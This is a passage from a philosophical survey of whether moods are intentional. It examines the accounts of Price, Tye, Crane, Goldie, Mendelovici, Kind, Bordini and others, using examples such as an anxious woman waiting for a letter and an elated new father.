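Price explains the difference by distinguishing two kinds of content. *Descriptive* content represents how things are, and *directive* content represents something to be done. Dannie's panic has both. It represents a threat as present, without specifying what the threat is, and it directs her to protect herself by fleeing, lashing out or cowering. An apprehensive mood has only descriptive content, which represents a threat as likely. We should therefore expect Dannie to feel an urge to run, or to be torn between running and hiding, and an apprehensive person to be ready to run without feeling an urge to.

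The difference in descriptive content is hard to maintain. Price reports that Dannie felt that something terrible was *about to happen*, which sounds much like what an apprehensive mood is supposed to represent. A present threat is something that may soon do harm, so the two descriptions differ mainly in how close and how likely the harm is.

The difference in motivation can at least be tested. Price cites evidence that people in objectless panic are strongly motivated to flee, although researchers disagree about whether the panic causes this urge directly or people are trying to escape an unpleasant state. The evidence supports her account of panic, but she also needs apprehension to lack such an urge, which Kos denies.

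### Nostalgia

Price's account suits forward-looking moods, but Grzankowski and Textor object that nostalgia is backward-looking. A nostalgic person is inclined to remember past events and take pleasure in them. If nostalgia is about anything, which they doubt, it is about what actually happened, not what is likely to happen soon.

This would refute the claim that every mood represents the near future, but Price leaves open whether all moods concern the future, calling it an interesting question in a note. On her theory, a mood's content would depend on the situation it helps people deal with, which may differ from what the mood makes them think of. If nostalgia had persisted because happy memories comforted people who were cut off from their friends, its content might concern their present isolation, even though the memories concern the past.

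However, this answer depends on finding such a function, and it is easy to invent one. Price admits that claims about the functions of moods are especially hard to establish, and the case is harder to make for nostalgia than for apprehension. If nostalgia is a by-product of how memory works, her theory gives it no content.

### The same anxious morning on both accounts

Before her post arrives, the woman in bed is quicker than usual to notice threats. Unpleasant memories come to her easily, and her body is slightly readier to act. When the letter from the bank comes, she sees the alarming phrases first and takes them for signs of trouble.

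For Sizer, that describes her mood completely, apart from the uneasy feeling that goes with it. The mechanisms that control her attention and memory have a different bias, which is not about the letter, the day or anything else. Her worry, which the mood helped to cause, is about the letter.

Price would accept nearly all of this description. She would add that this kind of apprehension has helped people in the past when they were in unusual danger, and that on some of those occasions it carried the information that they were in such danger. What triggered the woman's mood therefore represents that a threat is more likely than usual. Suppose the owner of the smoke alarm turns up the dial only on days when the risk of fire is high. The alarm works as it did before, but someone who knows about this habit can now tell from the dial when a fire is more likely.

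Current scientific usage fits both Sizer's account and Price's. *The evolutionary origins of mood and its disorders (2012)* describes moods as arising when good or bad experiences change a person's threshold for responding to later events, and some mathematical models treat mood as a running record of reward. Sizer could identify the mood with the changed threshold, while Price could point out that the threshold changed for a reason.

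The two accounts may not be about the same state. Price attributes content to the signal that triggers an apprehensive mood, and deliberately leaves open which of the resulting changes are parts of the mood and which are only its effects. Someone could therefore accept that the signal represents a likely threat and still agree with Sizer that the mood is the bias the signal produces, and that the mood represents nothing. To show that the mood itself has content, Price would have to count the signal as part of the mood or show that the bias also meets her two conditions.

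Price's account has the practical advantage of allowing the woman's anxiety to be wrong. If her day is no more dangerous than any other, then what triggered her mood misrepresents the day. This could happen most mornings, since a mechanism designed not to miss threats may produce many false alarms. Sizer could say only that the bias is unhelpful in the circumstances.

Price also offers two explanations of the woman's reaction to the letter. If threats really are more likely today, she needs less evidence than usual to take the letter as a threat, and her mood gives her some reason to worry. Alternatively, her mood may only draw her attention to the alarming phrases, which are then her reason to worry. The second explanation would preserve Lormand's observation that we cite moods as causes and not as reasons, but reject his conclusion that moods have no content.

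None of this explains why her anxiety feels as it does. An insurance analyst can calmly believe that a threat is more likely than usual, without feeling anything like someone who wakes up anxious. So if Price is right, her account helps Brentano more than it helps the intentionalists, who still have to find a content that explains the feeling.

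## 1995 to 2008: moods as directed at the body or the whole world

In 1995 Dretske admitted that he did not know what to say about a general feeling of depression, though the theory he was defending left little room for exceptions. In *Experience as Representation*, he holds that the properties an experience represents things as having completely determine its phenomenal character. He also accepted a *tracking theory* of representation, on which a state represents whatever it reliably varies with, or has the function of varying with. Both ideas fit the experience of seeing a ripe tomato, which presents a colour, and the visual system plausibly has the function of tracking colours. But a general feeling of depression does not obviously present any property, and it is hard to say what its function might be to track.

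Over the next 13 years, philosophers suggested two main answers: that moods represent the state of the body, and that they represent the world as a whole or something nearly as general.

### The body out of balance

Michael Tye, who like Dretske wanted to explain consciousness through representation, proposed in 1995 that moods are directed at the body. Mendelovici (2013) summarizes his view in *Pure Intentionalism About Moods and Emotions*. According to Tye, a certain range of physical states makes up a person's "functional equilibrium", and she experiences no mood while her body stays within it. When her body leaves this range, she represents the departure, and this accounts for what her mood feels like.

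The proposal fits a tracking theory, because any animal benefits from keeping track of its own condition. It also matches Tye's view that a pain represents damage to part of the body. If late-night coffee caused the woman to wake up anxious, Price's and Tye's accounts disagree about whether her mood is accurate. On Price's account, it represents a threat as more likely than usual, so on an ordinary day it is mistaken. On Tye's account, it is accurate because the coffee really has disturbed her body. But when people tell her that she has no reason to be anxious, they are not talking about the state of her body.

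Mendelovici doubts that there are enough bodily states to account for all our moods. She cites a 1962 experiment by Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer, in which the arousal from an injection of epinephrine (adrenaline) could accompany either anger or euphoria. There may be subtle bodily differences between the two, but she doubts that awareness of them could explain why the two feel so different. We also do not notice some of the bodily changes that matter most to moods, such as the release of the hormone cortisol.

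Tye could answer that we represent these changes without having concepts of them. You can see a precise shade of blue and fail to recognize it later, and perhaps we represent our cortisol levels similarly. The comparison doesn't help much, though, because the shade still looks blue, whereas nothing about feeling anxious resembles a hormone level. As Mendelovici says, lacking a concept of something does not explain how representing it comes to feel the way it does.

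The bodily changes we do notice also seem to leave something out. During an anxiety attack a person may sweat, struggle to breathe and feel her heart race, but a runner at the top of a hill may notice all three changes and feel fine. Mendelovici thinks the attack also involves a feeling of unsettledness or urgent discomfort that none of these changes captures.

The body does not explain emotions by itself either. Suppose you are looking at a dog and a raccoon, and you could be equally afraid of either one. Mendelovici thinks that fearing the dog would feel different from fearing the raccoon, even if you saw the same animals and sensed the same bodily changes. Moods do not raise this difficulty, since they do not single out one thing. But an anxious mood feels a lot like anxiety about an exam, and this resemblance needs explaining if the mood is only about the body while the other anxiety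 is about the exam.

Tye's later view involves both the body and the outside world. In *The Experience of Emotion*, Tye (2008) takes up Searle's example of a sudden sense of elation and asks how it could be intentional if it involves no thought. A dog is delighted to see its master after several days, but its delight does not seem to include a belief that the master has come home. Someone can be terrified of spiders without believing that they pose any risk. According to Mendelovici, Tye's answer is that an emotion represents its object as having a certain value, such as being threatening, and as causing or accompanying a disturbance in the body. When an emotion seems to have no object, its object may be very general or may keep changing, as in road rage, which is directed at one driver after another.

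This helps with the insurance analyst who calmly believes that a threat is more likely than usual. She represents a threat but no disturbance in her body. However, if she has just run upstairs, she represents both and may still be calm. Tye could say that anxiety requires representing the threat as *causing* the pounding heart, but then he would face a different objection from Mendelovici, that a frightening dog seems scary in itself and not because of what it is doing to us. His other option is to say that the analyst only believes there is a threat, whereas an anxious person represents it in a more perceptual way. Whether someone is anxious would then depend largely on how they represent the threat, and not just on what they represent.

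Changing objects do not explain the case of the woman in bed either, because her anxiety begins before there is anything specific for it to be about. Tye needs the very general object to explain her case.

### Could contentment feel like anxiety?

Crane had already argued for such an object in 1998. He was defending only the claim that all mental states are intentional, so he did not need to show that a mood's content fixes how it feels. Much of his argument tries to show that Searle's view of undirected anxiety has a consequence that is hard to accept:

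1. Someone who cannot say what she is anxious about may still be anxious about something, so her failure to answer proves nothing.
2. Anxiety about an exam and undirected anxiety are both anxiety, so they have something in common. Since Searle appeals to what is obvious to us, it must be something that an anxious person can notice.
3. If undirected anxiety is not intentional, then what the two have in common is not intentional either. It must be a bare feel, or *quale* (plural *qualia*).
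4. A bare feel has no built-in connection with any particular kind of mental state, so the feel that anxiety has could have belonged to contentment instead.
5. It is very hard to believe that contentment could feel to someone the way anxiety feels to me.
6. It is better to say that anxiety is a way in which the world appears to the anxious person.

The claim about what the two kinds of anxiety share is open to doubt, because they might share their effects. Crane considers this possibility. He suggests that anxious people cannot concentrate, worry obsessively about trivial details and are jumpy, while contented people go about their daily tasks with enthusiasm. He objects that these forms of behaviour are directed at things, so they could define only directed anxiety. But a state can have directed effects without being directed. For example, low blood sugar is not directed at anything, but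 it may make someone snap at her colleagues.

So Sizer could say that both kinds of anxiety share a bias in attention. Crane can exclude this only because he requires the common element to be noticeable. That is a fair requirement for Searle, but not for Sizer, who thinks we sometimes have to work out our moods from our behaviour. If we accept the requirement, bare feels follow by definition, since a quale is a noticeable property of an experience that represents nothing.

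The weakest step is from bare feels to swapped feels. It draws on a familiar thought experiment about colour, in which ripe tomatoes look to you the way grass looks to me, although we both call tomatoes red and stop at red lights. Crane notes that most defenders of qualia, including Sydney Shoemaker, think such a swap is possible. He suggests that this possibility is part of the idea of qualia, because qualia "point to" nothing beyond themselves that could tie them to one kind of state.

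The way a state feels might represent nothing and still determine what the state does, just as the shape of a key is not about any lock but determines which locks the key will open. Anxiety is unpleasant, and people who feel it generally want it to stop, whereas contented people are happy to stay as they are. If the unpleasantness is part of how anxiety feels, and wanting it to stop comes with the unpleasantness, then no state that felt like anxiety could do what contentment does.

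This would also explain why the swap seems plausible for colours and absurd for emotions. Seeing red is not in itself much more or less pleasant than seeing green, so exchanging them need not change what anyone does. An intentionalist could reply that unpleasantness consists in representing something as bad. That may be true, but it needs a separate argument, because the possibility of swapping feels does not establish it.

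Crane's test for bare feels can also be applied to his own proposal. He identifies contentment by what it does and asks whether it could have felt different. We can likewise ask whether someone could go about his daily tasks with enthusiasm while the world appeared threatening to him. If Crane says that such a man would not really be content, a defender of bare feels can say the same of the man whose contentment supposedly feels like anxiety. A defender could also accept that contentment might feel like anxiety, since being hard to believe does not make it impossible.

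### From a bare feel to a bleak world

Even if there are no bare feels of anxiety, Crane still has to show that the woman's anxiety is directed at something. He distinguishes being anxious for oneself from being anxious for someone else. Since anxiety for someone else would be directed, he concludes that Searle's examples are cases of being anxious for oneself, which means regarding the world as a potentially disturbing place for oneself. But this leaves out the possibility that a person is anxious without being anxious *for* anyone, which is presumably what Searle had in mind.

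Depression gives Crane better support. To a depressed person, the world seems pointless and colourless, and nothing seems worth doing. As the depression lifts, things regain their significance, and Crane observes that this can happen to people who were never able to say what they were depressed about. If coming out of depression is partly a change in how the world appears, then being depressed partly consists in the world appearing a certain way. But the bleak appearance could instead be an effect of depression, in which case the depression itself might have no object.

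Voltolini (2013), in *The Mark of the Mental*, objects that depression fails both of Crane's own tests for intentionality. Intentional states can be about things that do not exist, but Voltolini does not see how anyone could be depressed about a non-existent world. Intentional states also present their objects under a particular aspect, so people can fail to realise that two states have the same object, as when they thought of Venus as the morning star and as the evening star without knowing they were one planet. It is unclear how depression could cause a similar confusion about the world.

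These objections rely on too strict a test for intentionality. You must exist to think about yourself, but the thought is still about you. Crane requires only that a state presents its object in some way, such as bleak or threatening, not that this misleads anyone about which object it is. Voltolini attributes a different reply to him, that moods are complex states made up of simpler intentional states. If the simpler states are bodily sensations, which Crane takes to be directed at parts of the body, this reply would bring him close to Tye's first view.

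### Average values and tinted spectacles

William Seager, like Tye in 2008, explained how emotions feel by what they represent about the value of things and the state of the body. He then suggested, in a phrase that Mendelovici quotes, that moods are "reflections of the base or average" of these values. This version does not obviously require a gloomy person to have the world as such in mind. For example, a woman might find her coffee delicious and the radio news mildly interesting on most days. On a gloomy day both seem worse than usual, although the coffee still seems better than the news.

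This would explain how someone in a gloomy mood can enjoy a cup of coffee, which is puzzling if everything should seem bleak to them. But a set of experiences can have an average that none of them represents, just as the people in a lift have an average height that none of them is thinking about. If a gloomy mood consists only in valuing things less on average, it is a pattern among states that have content and need not have content itself. If the gloomy person does represent the average, Seager would have to explain how she can do so when she has just woken and has few experiences to average.

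Fish developed a related idea in 2005, comparing an emotion or mood to tinted spectacles. In a neutral mood he sees his cat as white, fluffy and lovable, and in an irritable mood he may see it as annoying. On this view, a mood changes how we perceive things and is not an additional experience with its own object.

Oreffo (2019), in *Mentality as Nonderivative Intentionality*, agrees that moods are directed at the world but rejects the comparison with tinted spectacles. We can imagine someone's senses fading one by one until only her anxiety is left. The spectacles would have nothing to tint, yet she would still be anxious. This is a good objection, and the woman lying in bed is not far from such a case. Oreffo also argues that real tinted spectacles make us see less accurately, whereas joyful people see no less accurately than anxious ones. That is less convincing, because seeing a harmless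 cat as annoying may well be a mistake.

### Goldie: one feeling, more or less specific

Goldie approached moods through the feelings involved in emotions. In *Emotions, feelings and intentionality*, Goldie (2002) distinguishes two kinds of feeling, both of which have objects. A *bodily feeling* is directed at the condition of one's body, though it can also reveal something about the world outside, such as a nearby danger. *Feeling towards* is directed at the object of the emotion, which may be a person, thing, event, action or state of affairs, and involves a special way of thinking about that object.

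Goldie explains what is special about emotional feelings by analogy with a well-known argument by Frank Jackson. Jackson imagined a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has never seen any colours. When she sees red for the first time, she seems to learn something. Goldie argues that someone who knew every fact about danger but had never felt fear would likewise gain a new way of thinking about danger when she first felt afraid. He concludes that even if everything is physical, the concepts of science alone cannot capture what emotional feelings are like, whereas Dretske and Tye had hoped they could.

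On Goldie's distinction, the analyst thinks of the threat without feeling, while an anxious person thinks of it with feeling. Mendelovici reports that, for Goldie, this is at least partly a difference in the content of their thoughts, even though both thoughts concern the same danger. But Goldie would have to say what the additional content is, which is what the intentionalist already needed to find.

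Goldie extended the account to moods by making their objects less specific. He thought that moods and emotions differ only in degree. Someone might start the morning angry with her brother for forgetting her birthday, be angry with her whole family by lunchtime, and by evening be angry about everything and nothing in particular. In Goldie's terms, her emotion has *diffused* into a mood. A mood can also *focus* into an emotion, as the woman's anxiety does when it settles on the letter from her bank. Sizer treats the worry about the letter as a new state, whereas Goldie thinks the feeling she already has becomes more specific. Goldie's view fits how gradual such changes can be, since people often cannot say when a bad mood became anger at someone.

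However, a gradual change does not show that an emotion and a mood are the same kind of state. Goldie described moods as "residues" of emotions, and Grzankowski and Textor reply that a residue can differ in kind from what produced it. When you look at the sky and judge that it will rain, the judgement is over in a moment, but it leaves a belief that may last all day, and that belief is not just a very long judgement. An episode of anger might likewise leave behind an angry mood that is a different sort of state.

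The main objection from Grzankowski and Textor is that emotions can be as general as you like. A man is angry with Christopher, then with everyone at the meeting, then with people in general. His blood is boiling, he cannot concentrate, and he shouts that he hates people. Grzankowski and Textor say that he is feeling a very widely directed emotion and is not merely in an angry mood. They add that if someone hates Fido, Ruff and himself, and nothing else exists, then he hates everything, but it would be odd if this guaranteed that he was in a hateful mood. Goldie could reply that hating each thing separately is different from having a feeling about the world as a whole. He would find it harder to deny that the shouting man is feeling an emotion.

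Oreffo, who also distinguishes moods from emotions by how general their objects are, tries to answer a similar example from Hatzimoysis, outrage at the whole world. Oreffo starts with *Weltschmerz*, or despair at the state of the world, and thinks that it feels just like a mood of despair and seems to be an emotion only because the person also has beliefs about what is wrong with the world. Oreffo thinks outrage works the same way. But outrage seems to differ from an irritable mood in more than the beliefs that come with it. An outraged person wants to do something about what outrages her, while an irritable person may not want to do anything in particular.

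Uriah Kriegel, who later defended his own account of moods as directed at things in general, replies that an emotion never represents its object in exactly the way a mood does. Grzankowski and Textor consider this reply ad hoc, and report that Kriegel grants that it does not explain why moods are diffuse.

Fish had pointed out that, conversely, an emotion with a specific object can spread as widely as a mood. When he is angry with his boss for treating him unfairly, he may slam his office door or kick his cat. Oreffo replies that an emotion and a mood often occur together because they have the same cause. A novelist who is praised may be proud of her new book and also in a contented mood, which can continue after she stops thinking about the book. This is plausible, and it would allow Fish's anger to be directed at his boss alone, while an irritable mood explains why he kicks the cat.

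The shouting man is therefore the more serious problem for Goldie's way of telling moods from emotions. The example does not show that moods are not directed at the world, since states of different kinds can have the same object, as when you both fear and admire the same person. It does not affect Crane's argument, because Crane never tried to define moods by the size of their objects.

### Does the woman have the whole world in mind?

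Another objection to the idea that moods are directed at the world comes from Mendelovici, who thinks it makes moods too intellectual, since nobody could be in one without being able to represent the world as a whole, or at least some unspecified object. It seems doubtful that a baby, or a dog that is restless all afternoon, can do this.

Tye's discussion of the delighted dog suggests an answer, because a state can represent something without involving any thought about it. The meaning of "the world" also matters. Oreffo mentions several possibilities, including everything in space and time, and does not choose between them. Broad's suggestion that a mood concerns one's present surroundings would be less demanding, since a dog can take in a whole room at a glance. The woman's anxiety could fit this suggestion even though it goes with her when she leaves the room, because it could concern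 wherever she happens to be, much as the word "here" does. The objection is therefore strongest against the most ambitious readings of "the world".

Grzankowski and Textor ask why people in angry moods look for things to be angry about, as Shand's ill-tempered man does when he stops complaining about his dinner and finds something else to complain about. They say his search is a mystery if his anger is already directed at everything. But general attitudes often lead people to look for particular examples. Someone who thinks the whole government is corrupt may read the newspaper in search of scandals.

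A harder problem is that there seem to be two kinds of elation. A person can feel that everything is great, or she can simply feel elated. Mendelovici thinks that these feel different, and the same presumably goes for feeling that everything is terrible and just feeling sad. If all elation represents the world as good, then both kinds have the same content, and an intentionalist cannot explain why they feel different.

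Oreffo's treatment of Weltschmerz suggests that the elation may be the same in both cases, and that the person who says everything is great has also made a judgement about the world. This would explain what she says without requiring two kinds of elation. But it works only if people who report a difference in the feeling itself are mistaken. It also implies that the woman who simply feels elated is representing the world as good, even if she sincerely says that her elation has nothing to do with the world.

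Bordini turns this difficulty into a dilemma. If every mood is manifestly directed at the world, then every mood obviously has content, and it is a mystery why anyone thought moods were a problem for intentionalism. If some moods do not seem to be directed at the world, then describing them as directed at it is inaccurate. A theory that offers only one kind of content, that the world is a certain way, also cannot explain how these moods differ from moods that do seem to be about the world.

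The first half of the dilemma is weaker than it looks, because people can overlook something that is manifest once they attend to it. Oreffo suggests that we might overlook the world as the object of a mood because, when someone asks what we are anxious about, we look for a particular thing, and the world is not one particular thing among others. If so, Searle's question would be a poor way to find a mood's object, and the problem of moods would have a solution without being trivial.

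The second half depends on whether there are moods that do not seem to be about the world. Bordini gives two reasons to think there are. People often feel the same mood whatever they encounter, and the world does not seem in any way responsible for it. He contrasts moods with visual experiences, since a person can describe a mood by saying how she feels, but it is hard to describe a visual experience without describing things in the world. These reasons are not decisive, because a mood about the world in general could also survive most changes in what someone encounters. But they support taking people seriously when they report that their moods do not seem to be about the world.

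Bordini adds that the appeal to the world is ad hoc, because nobody would make it except to save intentionalism. Oreffo does offer an independent reason. An anxious mood feels like anxiety about public speaking, and the content of that anxiety explains how it feels, so the mood probably has similar content. This argument depends on the claim that content explains how emotions feel, which critics would deny. Even if we accept that claim, the argument shows only that the mood and the emotion represent similar properties. Anxiety about public speaking represents the event as threatening, so the mood may also represent something like threat, but it doesn't follow that the mood represents *the world* as threatening. The woman in bed may be right that her anxiety is not about the world at all.

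## 2013 to 2017: moods as feelings with content but no object

Mendelovici argued in 2013 that an intentionalist can accept that the woman's anxiety is not about the world, or about any other object, and still hold that it has content. When the letter from the bank arrives, it will seem alarming to her. Before then, her anxiety may represent that same property, alarmingness, without representing anything as alarming.

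She made this proposal in a short paper on moods and in a longer chapter that starts with emotions. Kind's chapter against intentionalism appeared in the same book, and she and Kind discuss each other's chapters.

The short paper sets out two problems. The first is to find a content that fits how undirected moods feel, given that they do not seem to present any object as being a certain way. The second is to give a reason to believe they have this content. Transparency provides such a reason for colour, since all the blueness you find when you look at the sea seems to belong to the sea. Undirected moods lack this evidence because their quality does not seem to belong to any object.

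### What fear seems to find in a dog

Mendelovici calls scariness, annoyingness and the like *affective properties*. She thinks that in emotions these properties seem to belong to objects, as colours do in colour experiences. If you are afraid of a dog, all the scariness seems to be in the dog. Fear can also spread to a passer-by or a ringing phone, but she thinks a mood with a similar feel accompanies the emotion in such cases.

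Mendelovici does not settle what these properties are in the short paper, but in the chapter she argues that they are of their own kind and that nothing actually has them. She does not think scariness is an ordinary physical property, because dogs and economies can both be scary, and any physical features they share would make a long, untidy list unlike what we seem to notice in fear. Nor does she think it is a tendency to cause fear in us, because a scary dog seems scary in itself. She compares affective properties to David Chalmers's Edenic colours, the simple colours that things seem to have if we take our experience at face value, but that Chalmers thinks nothing really has.

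Every emotion is therefore mistaken about its object. Mendelovici compares emotions to highlighter pens to explain why they are still useful. The lines you highlight in a document are not really yellow, but the ink helps you find what matters to you. Similarly, fear marks a dog as scary, and the mistake helps protect us because we reliably fear things that are likely to harm us. She can still say that it is appropriate to fear a rabid doberman and inappropriate to fear a sleeping three-legged poodle, because only the first fear serves your interests and responds to the kind of thing that fear usually tracks.

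This lets the intentionalist explain how fear differs from the state of the insurance analyst, who calmly believes that a threat is likely. The analyst's thought is about an ordinary property, such as being likely to cause harm, whereas fear represents scariness itself. On this view, the two states feel different because their contents differ. Goldie's account needed such a difference in content but did not provide one.

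Mendelovici denies that these properties are an extravagance. She says she isn't adding anything to the world, since she claims only that we represent them. But the properties may not explain much. We can identify scariness only as the property that things seem to have when we are afraid of them, so saying that fear represents scariness doesn't tell us much about why fear feels the way it does.

### Alarm with nothing alarming

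On this view, an undirected mood is what remains of an emotion when you take away its object. It represents an affective property as *unbound*, meaning that it does not attribute the property to anything. In the highlighter analogy, we experience the colour of the ink without any highlighted text. This explains why the woman's anxiety feels undirected but also similar to anxiety about an exam.

We never see blue without seeing something blue, even if it is only a patch of sky, so Mendelovici needs other examples of bare properties. Her main one is the stray idea of a cat. She adds that, according to many theories, thoughts are made of simpler representations, and it would be natural for these to occur on their own sometimes. She also mentions a possible example from vision, the "brain-gray" we experience when our eyes are closed, but admits that we may experience it as the colour of a region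 in front of us.

But the cat example comes from thought, and the idea of a cat hardly feels like anything compared with a bad bout of anxiety. Apart from moods, brain-gray is her only candidate for a vivid experience that has content but no object. A mood would have to be as simple in structure as an isolated idea and yet as vivid as a perception. The cat example doesn't show that this is possible, though it may be.

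Kind finds it unclear what representing unbound scariness would be. If it means representing that scariness is present, then the mood still attributes scariness to something, though to something unidentified. Mendelovici replies that representing unbound scariness does not involve representing that scariness is present, just as having the idea of a cat does not involve thinking that a cat is present.

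Hatzimoysis (2017), in *Representationalism and the Intentionality of Moods*, argues that the proposal rests on three confusions. The first is about objects. Whatever we think about is the object of our thought, whether it is a cat, a change in the weather or a property such as rectangularity. So if a mood represents a property, the property is its object. This is mostly a dispute about words, because Mendelovici grants that moods are in some sense directed at their contents. She says they do not present any object as having the property. Bourget and Mendelovici (2023), in *Is Intentionality a Relation?*, do not separate objects from contents at the start, since they doubt that the distinction is obvious before we have a theory.

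The second alleged confusion is between scariness, which a frightening dog seems to have, and fear, which is a state of the person afraid of it. Mendelovici writes that in an undirected mood we feel "the fear, joy, or anxiety" without experiencing anything as having "these affective qualities", which treats the two as the same. This may only be loose wording, since in a note to the same paper she distinguishes a dog's threateningness from a person's fear of it. Still, the distinction raises a difficulty. When the woman examines how she feels, she would say she finds anxiety, not alarmingness. If she is noticing a feature of herself, it is not the property that the letter will later seem to have.

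Hatzimoysis then asks what "unbound" means, and considers three answers:

- The property does not belong to one particular thing only. But that is true of every property.
- Nothing has the property. He finds it hard to understand how someone could be in a mood that represents such a property.
- The subject thinks of the property merely as a property. But considering triangularity in this way is an exercise in logic or metaphysics, and it is not clear why considering scariness in this way should move anyone.

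Mendelovici calls a property "unbound" when a mood represents it without attributing it to anything, which doesn't exactly match any of these readings. The word describes how the mood represents the property, not what the property is like. She does think that nothing has affective properties, but that applies equally to the scariness we attribute to dogs and the scariness in a fearful mood.

Even so, the point about triangularity makes it reasonable to ask why a bare property should have any emotional effect. The chapter's view allows the answer that the idea of scariness has no emotional effect because thoughts do not represent the same property that fear does. Someone who accepts only the short paper cannot rely on that answer, because the paper leaves open what affective properties are.

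If the woman's mood attributes nothing to anything, it cannot be true or false, any more than the bare idea of a cat can. People who tell her that she has no reason to be anxious would therefore be wrong if they meant that her mood is false. Price's account allowed the mood to be false on a safe day. Mendelovici would probably have to treat it as she treats the fear of the poodle, as a response that doesn't fit the woman's interests or what usually causes it.

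Hatzimoysis wants more than this from a theory of moods. He thinks we attribute an object to a mood to make the mood intelligible, as when we understand a man's anxiety by learning that he is in danger. The object must therefore be the kind of thing that could affect him. A monster under the bed qualifies because it could hurt a child if it existed, but alarmingness that belongs to nothing could not affect anyone. Mendelovici could explain the woman's anxiety by whatever triggered it, but then the mood's cause, rather than its content, would make it intelligible.

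### The father and his daughter

Kind grants that moods have content, but she argues that the way a mood feels can change while its content stays the same, and vice versa. Neither would be possible if, as intentionalism holds, the way a mood feels were identical to its content. Her objection does not depend on whether unbound properties make sense.

She first argues against the idea that moods feel as they do because they represent the body. When another driver cuts her off, she is vividly aware of her flushed face and trembling hands. But when she is irritable for several days, she feels on edge, prone to snap and not quite herself, and these feelings do not seem to come from awareness of her body. Her body may well be in an unusual state, and her mood may even represent it, but that is not enough to explain how she feels.

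Moods might instead be directed at one thing after another. Kind imagines an elated woman out for a walk. The shop across the road looks less shabby than usual, her taciturn neighbour looks less menacing, and the car horns and the smell of an overflowing dumpster do not bother her. On this view, the objects of her mood keep changing, but her elation may feel the same throughout.

An intentionalist could answer that the mood contributes only the wonderfulness, which stays the same, while sight, hearing and smell contribute the changing objects. Kind anticipates a similar answer in a note and suggests that it is best developed as Mendelovici's view. Hatzimoysis has a different objection to the idea that a mood's objects change. A gloomy man can hear that a tune is jolly, but counting the tune as an object of his gloom because he has come across it doesn't help us understand why he is gloomy.

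In Kind's best-known example, a man has been elated for hours, ever since his daughter was born, and his elation deepens as he rocks her to sleep. Kind thinks his daughter need not seem rosier and more wonderful to him than she did a minute ago, and that his elation could also lessen without her seeming any less wonderful.

Kind argues that it doesn't help to make the whole world the object, because a mood can deepen without the world seeming any different. She supports this with pairs of remarks that make sense. Someone might say that her depression is no worse than yesterday although everything seems blacker, or that the world seems no blacker than yesterday although she is sinking deeper into depression. Kind sees no reason, apart from attachment to a theory, not to take such remarks at face value.

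The second remark is more damaging to intentionalism than the first. If the world can seem blacker while the depression feels the same, then a feeling cannot be identical with its content. Content could still determine how the depression feels, since two different contents might produce the same feeling. But if depression can deepen while everything it represents stays the same, then content doesn't determine how it feels, and the weaker versions of intentionalism are false too.

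The remarks may not describe feelings. "Depression" often means a condition that lasts for weeks, so someone who says that her depression is no worse than yesterday may be talking about this condition, while "everything seems blacker" describes how she feels today. The father's case is harder to explain this way, because he feels his elation at that moment.

Those who think that moods represent both the body and the world might say that the father becomes more aware of a warmth in his chest while his daughter and the world seem the same. Kind replies that adding the body does not help with the elated woman, whose feeling stays the same while the objects around her change. Kind also says that these theories would have to explain how two types of content can produce a unified feeling.

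On Mendelovici's view, the father's daughter does not need to seem any different to him as his elation deepens, because his elation does not represent her. But it would have to represent a stronger affective property, and Kind finds this just as implausible. Mendelovici replies that what the father represents does change, but he doesn't have to believe anything new, just as you don't when you think of a cat and then of an octopus. She also doesn't think the many degrees of elation are a problem, since we may be able to arrange affective properties along a few dimensions, as we do with colours.

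I don't think Kind's example can refute this version of intentionalism. For Mendelovici, the elation the father feels and the property he represents are the same thing, so he cannot notice one changing without the other. Kind's example does count against theories that say how the daughter or the world must seem to him, since he can check whether they seem different.

However, this defence is not a reason to accept the view. Mendelovici admits that introspection alone gives us no reason to think that the father's changing mood is a change in what he represents.

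### Looking for the elation

Kind also argues that no other content would do better, because moods are not transparent. When you try to attend to your elation, your attention stays on the elation and what it feels like, instead of passing to something else as it does with Harman's tree. Kind cites Ronald de Sousa, who observes that people who try to turn their attention from an emotion to the world often end up attending only to their own state of mind. She adds that it is hard to say what attending to an unbound property could be.

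If you are attending to an intrinsic feature of the mood, one it has apart from anything it represents, then intentionalism is false whatever content the mood has. Both sides agree that we notice something we call elation, but Mendelovici thinks it is a represented property, while Kind thinks it is a feature of the experience. The remark "I am attending to my elation" is compatible with both views, so it can't show that Kind is right.

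Her more modest conclusion is safer. Intentionalists usually treat transparency as an obvious fact about vision that their theory explains. Transparency is not obvious in moods, so even if intentionalists could explain away the apparent counterexamples, they would lose their main reason for extending the theory to moods.

### Mendelovici's argument from emotions

Mendelovici agrees that moods do not support her view directly, but she thinks that emotions support it indirectly. Her argument has two premises:

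1. Undirected moods involve the same affective qualities as the corresponding emotions.
2. The affective qualities of emotions are represented properties.
3. Therefore, the affective qualities of undirected moods are represented properties.

She gives two reasons for the first premise. Undirected fear feels like fear directed at something, which is why we call both fear. Moods also often cause the matching emotions. An irritated person soon becomes irritated at something in particular, as if the irritation had already been there without an object. The second reason is weaker because other theories can explain the same pattern. On Price's account, for instance, an apprehensive person is quick to become afraid because the mood has prepared her for threats, and the mood and the fear need not share any quality.

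Some moods, perhaps including boredom, may have no matching emotion. But people do get bored with particular things, and Mendelovici's argument requires only a directed state that feels the same as the mood, even if that state isn't an emotion. If some moods have no such counterpart, she suggests extending to them the conclusion about most moods.

The transparency of emotions supports the second premise. If all the scariness in your fear seems to belong to the dog, then it seems to be a property you represent the dog as having.

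### Bordini's dilemma

Bordini regards the appeal to unbound properties as the best account of moods that intentionalists have, because it accepts that some moods seem undirected and tries to explain why. But he objects that we have no good reason to believe it. He calls this the *motivation problem*, and he insists that a solution should persuade someone who has not taken a side on intentionalism. For such a person, the simplest explanation of why the qualities of moods do not seem to be represented is that they are not represented.

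Mendelovici's argument is meant to solve this problem, but Bordini thinks its second premise has two readings and the argument fails on both. On the first reading, affective qualities are represented properties *when they occur in emotions*. Introspection supports this, at least for someone who finds emotions transparent, but the conclusion about moods does not follow, because the same quality can play different roles in different settings. For example, being tall helps basketball players score, but it may not help table tennis players.

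On the second reading, affective qualities are represented properties wherever they occur, simply because of the kind of qualities they are. This makes the argument valid, but observing emotions is not enough to support the premise. Bordini illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose you want to know whether oak trees lose their leaves in winter, but all the oaks in your records grew on the north sides of hills. The records may show only that oaks on the north sides of hills lose their leaves. In the same way, a sample of emotions alone may show only what affective qualities are like in emotions, not what they are like in general.

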